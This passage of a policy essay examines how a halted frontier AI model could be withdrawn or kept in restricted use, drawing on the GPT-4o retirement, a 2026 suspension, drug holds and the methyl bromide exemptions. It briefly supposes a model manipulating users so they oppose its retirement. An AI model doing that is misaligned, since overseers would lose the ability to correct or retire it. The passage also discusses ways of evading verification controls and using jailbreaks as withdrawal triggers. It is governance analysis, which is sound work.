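The bank in this example depends on AI, but not necessarily on Heron. If last year's model can check the files nearly as well, the bank will need a few weeks to adjust to Heron's withdrawal. If only Heron can do it, the bank has to stop lending or quickly find people to check the files. A developer should therefore ask what customers would lose by moving to the next-best safe model. They would usually lose much less than if they had no AI at all.

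### The removal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users immediately lost access to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest that followed on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and about 13% described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) records similar grief among Japanese users.

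According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

The protesters were a small group. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and the 61,846 posts that Wu (2026) collected over eight months for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* came from 6,270. By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, although that was still roughly 800,000 people, according to *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App*. The percentage includes free users, who could not choose the model, so the share among paying subscribers was higher.

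OpenAI announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Protest on X peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not give in. In the months between, it had made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 friendlier and better at creative work, partly in response to the August complaints. The delay and the better replacements probably made the second withdrawal easier, though OpenAI may also have been more determined.

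Dependence can also make it harder to add safeguards to a model that stays in service. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, even if the user had chosen a different one. Among the posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand, about 21% opposed this kind of interference with the model's behaviour. Wu used an AI model to classify the posts and has published only preliminary checks of its accuracy, so the figure is approximate. A developer that restricts a halted model instead of withdrawing it may still face protests.

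*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If a model triggered a halt by manipulating people, those it had manipulated most might also be the most opposed to withdrawing it.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when Anthropic switched it off in response to the June 2026 export order. Forrester thought the shutdown was unlikely to cause businesses substantial harm, because most had not yet built the model into their products. Businesses that had done so received no warning. Access through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms ended the same day, according to the trade blog Tech Jacks Solutions.

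The main replacement was Opus 4.8, which had led a prominent ranking of AI models for about a week until Fable overtook it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. So customers went back to a model that had been among the world's best a few days earlier. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse their work became. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

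Security teams had more to lose from the suspension. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and that the order cut this work short. In their open letter of 14 June against the order, security executives argued that defenders needed the models to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Two days later, the letter had more than 125 signers, Fortune (2026) reported.

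The signers, like Anthropic, argued that other models could do what had alarmed the government. If so, defenders lost little when Fable went offline. Alex Stamos, a signer and former Facebook security chief, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that only the Mythos models could build fully autonomous attacks from the flaws they found. His account suggests that the letter is better evidence of dependence on Mythos, which few organisations had, than on Fable.

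The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported that the European Union was already pressing for guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defence. Such a guarantee would help European hospitals and power companies, but would make the model harder to withdraw if it proved dangerous.

| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
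|---|---|---|---|
| Time in service | About 15 months | About 21 months | 3 days |
| Notice | None beyond the launch announcement | About two weeks | None |
| Main replacement | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
| Outcome | OpenAI restored it within days | It stayed retired in ChatGPT | It returned after the government lifted the order |

### An early plan for withdrawing models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer could do if a model proved dangerous after release. The developer could block particular users, allow only approved ones, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its abilities, forbid some uses, or shut it down. The paper covers only models that the developer still controls.

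O'Brien and colleagues warned that dependence would grow as more people adopted a model and used it for more sensitive work. They noted that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many people relied on either. The cases in the table fit this warning, since customers had barely begun to use Fable but had used GPT-4o for more than a year. However, the cases differ in too many other ways to prove it.

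Later practice has also confirmed the value of partial limits. Because blocked requests to Fable go to a weaker model, most customers keep most of the service. When Mythos returned in June, approved organisations got it first, much as the paper had suggested for safety-critical customers. Such access would be unwise if attackers could break into those customers' accounts, which is why a company in one of the paper's hypothetical cases withdraws its model even from approved customers.

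The paper now seems to have somewhat exaggerated the risk that customers would switch to competitors. Kim found that only 8% of the replacements that named a new model involved a switch to a different provider. But these were routine retirements, and the old provider usually had a newer model ready. A developer that withdrew Heron during a halt would have only weaker models to offer, so it might lose many more customers.

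O'Brien and colleagues also expected the developer to choose the response. In June the government's order largely took that choice away from Anthropic.

### Do dependent users want a successor?

There is good evidence that dependence makes withdrawal harder. Users forced OpenAI to reverse one removal, and Kim documented hundreds of applications that programmers repaired only after a model was no longer available. Dependence might also weaken a halt by making users want something better than the halted model, but the evidence for that is mixed.

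GPT-4o's defenders wanted the old model rather than a better one. Among the posts Wu studied that gave a reason for keeping it, 28% complained that nothing equivalent was available. Businesses were also slow to adopt Fable, the most capable model. In the month after its return, Fable accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to the payments company Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. A separate Ramp breakdown for July, which Willison (2026) reproduces, puts Opus 4.8 at 28.0% of spending and Fable at 8.0%.

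Price was probably the main reason. The law firm Steptoe thought Fable was too expensive to be included in the tools lawyers buy. Fortune (2026) reported that frontier models' share of business usage had fallen from about 53% in early August to about 45% by September.

Customers buy new models that offer better value. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in less than a quarter after it launched GPT-5.6, which cost much less than Fable. Anthropic launched Opus 5 in July, and within weeks businesses were spending more on it than on Fable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper than Fable and better at many tasks. During a halt, a developer could meet some of this demand by cutting prices, or by training cheaper models if the halt applied only to dangerous ones.

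Withdrawal could create demand for a successor. Kim calls retirement "a forced upgrade funnel", because most users move to the newer model that their provider recommends. During a halt there would be no newer model, and customers might press for one sooner if they had lost Heron than if they could still use it. This is an inference. All the evidence comes from a period when new models arrived every few months, so it can't show what customers would want after a year without one.

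### Which remedies would help?

A tested fallback model is the most useful remedy. Anthropic says its apps switch automatically from Fable to an Opus model by default, so customers already see how the weaker model handles some of their requests. The fallback must lack the ability that caused the halt, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too. Software that makes it easy to change models is not enough. Among applications that already had it, 70% still changed models after the shutdown, about the same share as among applications without it.

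Longer notice also helps in ordinary retirements. On Kim's figures, doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late replacement by roughly 60% to 65%. Only 13% of replacements were late for an OpenAI service with a year's notice, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days. But 97% were late for another OpenAI model despite six months' notice. The date also has to be firm. When Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash, programmers kept moving away from it at the same slow rate, even as the new date approached.

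But if a halted model is dangerous, giving customers notice before withdrawing it keeps it in use until the notice period ends. If Heron can help someone build a virus, a year's notice gives people another year to use it for that. The developer should instead tell customers at launch that it may withdraw Heron immediately after certain findings, and tell them which model will replace it.

A developer could then let customers practise by announcing a withdrawal drill and switching Heron off for an hour, which would expose failures like the dog-breed application before a real withdrawal. Drills might do more to speed up repairs than to encourage preparation. Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two retirements. They were just as likely to be late the next time, but the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

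Contracts can give the developer the right to withdraw a model without paying damages, and can require safety-critical customers to keep a backup. O'Brien and colleagues recommend both. These terms would remove one reason to delay a withdrawal, but a hospital that had signed such a contract and had no working backup would still struggle without the model, and few developers would want to be responsible for switching it off.

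For the most critical services, limiting dependence from the start is safer. O'Brien and colleagues mention the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as a case where relying on a fallback could be riskier than restricting AI's role. Under a less extreme rule, an ambulance service could use Heron to write reports, but could use it to dispatch ambulances only if staff regularly did that job without it. The service would give up some speed on ordinary days.

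A rule like this matters most for vetted-user programmes, which favour power companies, hospitals and banks. If these organisations use a halted model only to find flaws in their software, losing it delays repairs, but if a power company uses it to run the grid, the developer may be unable to withdraw it safely.

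## What rules could keep restricted use from undoing a halt?

If hospitals or power companies can't quickly stop using a halted model, its continued use needs rules. The two most important are that a body with no stake in the model decides when the halt ends, and that permission to use the model lapses unless that body renews it. The main proposals for halting AI development partly cover who decides, but they barely cover permission to use a halted model because they focus on training.

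### What do the proposed halts say about existing models?

The draft agreement from MIRI is the most detailed. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². It sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations per run for further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. This is because people have already downloaded many of these models, so governments can't prevent their use, but they can prevent large modifications.

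These limits leave some room for further training. By MIRI's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, and so about 73 days to perform 10²³. An owner could train a model on them for a week without asking anyone, and for ten weeks with approval. No article specifies whether operations from separate runs on the same model count toward a single total.

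The agreement's technical body could also pause a training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but no article covers who may then use the partly trained model. MIRI acknowledges that its framework concentrates on training, and that a model able to cause a catastrophe through inference would need controls on inference too. In August 2025, it thought that running existing models did not obviously do enough to bring superintelligence closer. That is much harder to assume now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement.

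*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Government AI safety institutes would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, at intervals during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that the developer paused the model's development. The treaty's provisions don't cover use of the paused model, so the developer's staff could apparently keep using it, although the paper's review notes that in many other proposals test results decide both development and deployment.

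Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing, described earlier, is the only one of these plans that tells the developer to withdraw the model.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July, asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, but doesn't propose a halt. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. By 2 August, the letter had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), who are employees of AI companies and include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI said separately that it hoped to contribute to the work, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

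The letter does not address models already in use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted pacing to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new levels of ability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Defenders can harden software faster with a strong model than without one, so a complete ban on using the model would be hard to reconcile with a halt made for that reason.

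Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further than the letter, though not as far as supporting a halt. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but he outlined laws that would let a government block a model's release, its training and its use inside the company. A government with all three powers could treat training and use separately, which none of the treaty texts clearly allows.

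### Who should decide when the halt ends?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A developer with a halted model has an even plainer conflict of interest, because it would be judging both a product it sells and the training run that would replace that product.

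In the United States, a company can't decide for itself to restart a drug trial that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put on clinical hold. Under section 312.42 of the federal drug regulations, the company responds to the problems the FDA identified, and the FDA replies within 30 days. The trial can resume only after the FDA tells the company it may, so the hold stays in place if the FDA doesn't reply.

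The American pause on risky virus research had weaker rules. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The announcement allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

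Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, told the New York Times in December 2017 that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects. His agency had since exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. There was a good case for some of these exemptions. Ordinary mice don't fall ill with MERS, so scientists wanted a strain of the virus adapted to mice to test vaccines and drugs.

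The agency that had funded the experiments also decided which were urgent, and it let nearly half continue. All ten exemptions may have been right, but the agency was judging work it had funded. When the government lifted the pause that month, it moved the review of such proposals up to the health department, which suggests that officials also saw this problem.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Officials could read each of the 21 research plans, but nobody can read every request to a popular model. The pause also worked by withholding federal money, which the scientists needed but the largest AI developers don't need.

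A separate body would have its own problems. The FDA can rely on decades of experience with clinical trials, whereas Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said its tests can't certify a model as safe. Fees from drug companies also fund much of the FDA's drug review budget, an arrangement an AI institute should avoid. And a government can be arbitrary, as Anthropic argued about the order of June 2026.

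In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects judgements to be disputed under any procedure because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He still prefers a government's judgement to a company's. He is right, provided the government body publishes its reasons and the developer can appeal. The halt should continue during the appeal.

MIRI's draft usefully requires both the United States and China to accept any loosening of the limits, so a deadlock would leave the limits in place. MIRI also lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a field of alignment research with years of proven success. These conditions suit a halt that may last decades, but they would be far too demanding for a developer that stopped training because one model was good at hacking.

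### Permission that runs out

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, and it damages the ozone layer. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, ended its production and import in developed countries from 1 January 2005, with exemptions for critical uses. Under a 1997 decision of the treaty's members (decision IX/6), a government seeking an exemption had to show that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market, that no feasible substitute existed, and that somebody was working on substitutes. The members approved a tonnage for a particular year, and a government that wanted more for the next year had to apply again.

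The Environmental Protection Agency's figures show what happened in the United States:

| Year | Critical use authorised, in tonnes | Share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The United States has had no critical-use exemption since, but the ban was weak at first. In the two years before it began, the treaty allowed the country 30% of its 1991 level. The exemption for the first year of the ban was larger than that, although some of the gas had to come from existing stocks.

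The treaty set no limit on methyl bromide for quarantine, such as killing insects in timber before it is shipped. Worldwide quarantine use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, while the exemption that governments had to justify every year shrank almost to nothing. Besides the missing limit, one reason may be that quarantine officers had fewer substitutes than strawberry growers.

A permission to use Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, could expire in the same way. But Heron is not used up as a tonne of gas is, and its users keep the answers. Finding a substitute is a bigger difficulty. Growers could switch to other fumigants that did less harm to the ozone layer, but the obvious substitute for Heron is its successor, which the halt exists to prevent. Users seeking a renewal should therefore have to show progress towards something safer, such as a weaker model with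 better software or more staff to repair flaws.

If the parties can't agree, permission to use a halted model should expire. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock would instead end an emergency restriction. The head of the technical body can change the training limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it.

Expiry won't help much if renewal becomes a formality. The reviewers need a test that could lead them to refuse renewal, such as whether users have repaired most of the flaws Heron found since the last review.

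### A frozen version for a limited group

A rule that freezes the model's weights should also limit its memory, tools and computing power, because additions to these can make the model far more capable even if its weights stay the same. The rule should still let the developer improve the safety classifier. Training Heron itself to refuse more requests would be harder to allow, because inspectors would have to check that the training changed nothing else.

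MIRI suggests that inspectors could check that nobody is training by requiring slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so slow cables would allow only inference. This would probably work less well against reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks. A developer could collect those attempts on the slow machines and use them to train elsewhere.

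The clinical hold is again a helpful comparison for limiting who may use the model. During a hold, the company may not give the drug to new patients. Patients already in the trial should stop taking it unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue in the interest of their safety. Neither the company's need for income nor a patient's preference for the drug justifies an exception.

A similar rule would let a hospital keep using Heron for a while if switching it off suddenly would endanger patients, but would bar new customers. However, patients in a clinical trial have agreed to a risk that falls mainly on themselves, while people who would be harmed if someone used Heron to attack their bank or water supply have not agreed to any risk. The hospital's exception should therefore also depend on the danger to outsiders.

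A list limited to existing users would also be a poor choice after a cyber finding, because a browser maker that had never used Heron might do more good with it than a thousand customers who already depended on it. It is better to limit what people may do with the model and admit new users who need it for a permitted use.

AI research is the use most worth forbidding. Amodei has proposed a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a developer may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how far such measures would delay two milestones:

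| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait repeats as models improve. The group also estimated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the wait repeats while the delay happens once, and the forecasters want a full pause. But it supports the argument that a training halt does little if staff can keep using the best model for research.

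### Prices that leave no profit

The FDA also limits what a company may earn from an unapproved drug. Its expanded access rules let patients with a serious disease and no satisfactory alternative take such a drug outside a trial, as long as this doesn't interfere with the trials. If the company charges for the drug, section 312.8 of the regulations lets it recover only direct costs, such as ingredients, labour and shipping. It can't charge for past research or for a factory it built mainly for later commercial sales.

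For programmes that treat groups of patients, the company may add the cost of monitoring and reporting to what it charges. An independent accountant must approve the calculation. Permission to charge lasts at most a year, after which the company must ask again.

Suppose vetted users pay $50 per million output tokens for the AI model Heron, of which $20 covers computing and monitoring (these figures are invented). A rule limiting the price to cost would cut it to $20. That would remove the profit, but it would also increase demand. By contrast, cutting the price of a drug for a rare cancer doesn't increase the number of patients who have the disease. A cost-only price for an AI model therefore also needs a limit on use.

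Escrow avoids this problem. Users still pay $50 per million tokens, and the developer puts $30 of that into an account it can't withdraw from. If users buy 50 trillion tokens a quarter, the account gains $1.5 billion a quarter and holds $6 billion after a year. But the developer must not receive this money when the halt ends, because that would give it another incentive to end the halt. The account should pay out on a fixed date, whether or not the halt has ended, or fund repairs to the software in which Heron finds flaws.

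Both versions are harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A developer runs many models on the same chips, so it could count part of its research spending as the cost of serving Heron. The rule must also cover any successor with the same dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer could still profit greatly from Heron 2 while making nothing from Heron, and the commercial pressure to resume training would be stronger than before.

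### Withdrawal after an incident

A company testing a drug must tell the FDA within seven days of learning of an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. The agency can then order a hold by telephone. It still has to decide to do so, however, and with a halted model there may be no time for a decision. Some events should therefore end access automatically:

- Somebody steals the weights.
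- A jailbreak produces a working attack on a real system.
- The model acts outside the systems its user assigned to it.
- Somebody uses it for AI research.

Harmless cases should count as well, because the first serious misuse of Heron might do all the damage at once. In a drug trial, by contrast, the first deaths can warn doctors in time to protect most of the other patients.

If a model is automatically withdrawn after an incident, its developer has a reason not to look for incidents. One remedy is to have independent specialists work inside the company. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to using these embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as an employee, check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has since begun working with some evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

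Liability is another remedy. Amodei argues that following AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from being sued, in a passage that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval. The same should apply to a permit to serve a halted model, or the developer could rely on the permit to protect it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

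A rival or a prankster might try to provoke an incident to get Heron switched off. To limit the harm, the automatic step should move users to a fallback model while the outside body investigates.

### One set of rules for Heron

Suppose again that Heron set off a halt because it can break into well-protected computer systems, and that a public institute has the power to enforce these terms:

| Rule | Terms |
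|---|---|
| End of the halt | The institute decides within 60 days of an application, and the halt continues if it doesn't answer |
| Permission to use Heron | Lasts 90 days and lapses unless the institute renews it |
| Version | No further training, with a fixed set of tools and a limit on computing per task; the developer may strengthen the classifier |
| Users | Up to 200 organisations that maintain critical software, including government agencies on the same terms |
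| Uses | Finding and repairing flaws in their own systems; no AI research, including by the developer |
| Backlog | An organisation with 100 serious flaws still to repair stops searching until it has repaired some |
| Price | Users pay the normal price, and everything above direct costs goes towards repairs |
| Incident | Users move to a fallback model within an hour, and the institute has 14 days to restore access or end it |

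The backlog rule limits how many unrepaired flaws a thief could learn about by stealing a company's list. The company in the earlier example has 1,000 serious flaws and repairs 20 a week. If Heron finds every flaw in the first week, a thief could steal a list of several hundred unrepaired flaws for much of the next 50 weeks. Under the rule, the company stops searching after finding 100 flaws, then finds about 20 more each week as it repairs the old ones. It still finishes in about 50 weeks, but the list never contains more than 100 flaws. If money from the price rule pays for twice as many engineers, the company finishes in 25 weeks.

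The developer would object that customers cannot plan around a permission that may end in 90 days. That uncertainty is partly intended, because customers who expect to lose Heron will keep a working alternative. The developer would have a stronger objection if the rules applied to it alone, because competitors could sell similar models at a profit and use them to build better ones. The institute could then protect the public from Heron but do little to protect them from the ability that caused the halt. The rules therefore need to cover every developer with a comparable model.

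Defenders would dislike the backlog rule most. A security team wants to see all 1,000 flaws so that it can repair the worst ones first. A team that stops at 100 may spend weeks on minor faults while a disastrous one goes unnoticed, which is a serious drawback. The institute could let an organisation search everything once if the organisation protected the list of flaws as carefully as the developer protects Heron's weights. Defenders outside the 200 organisations would object instead to waiting for others to publish their repairs.

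A supporter of full withdrawal would say that each of these rules adds another thing that can fail. The history of exemptions partly supports this view. The American allowance for methyl bromide began above the previous limit, and nearly half of the halted virus projects got permission to continue. Heron would also remain on machines that somebody might break into. One reply is that the methyl bromide allowance eventually shrank almost to nothing, and that withdrawing Heron would leave the flaws in place for the next model to find.

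That reply depends on an institute that can inspect the developer's machines and refuse a renewal. If no such institute existed when the halt began, the developer would have to enforce the rules in the table on itself, and the argument for withdrawing the model would be the stronger one until someone else could enforce them.
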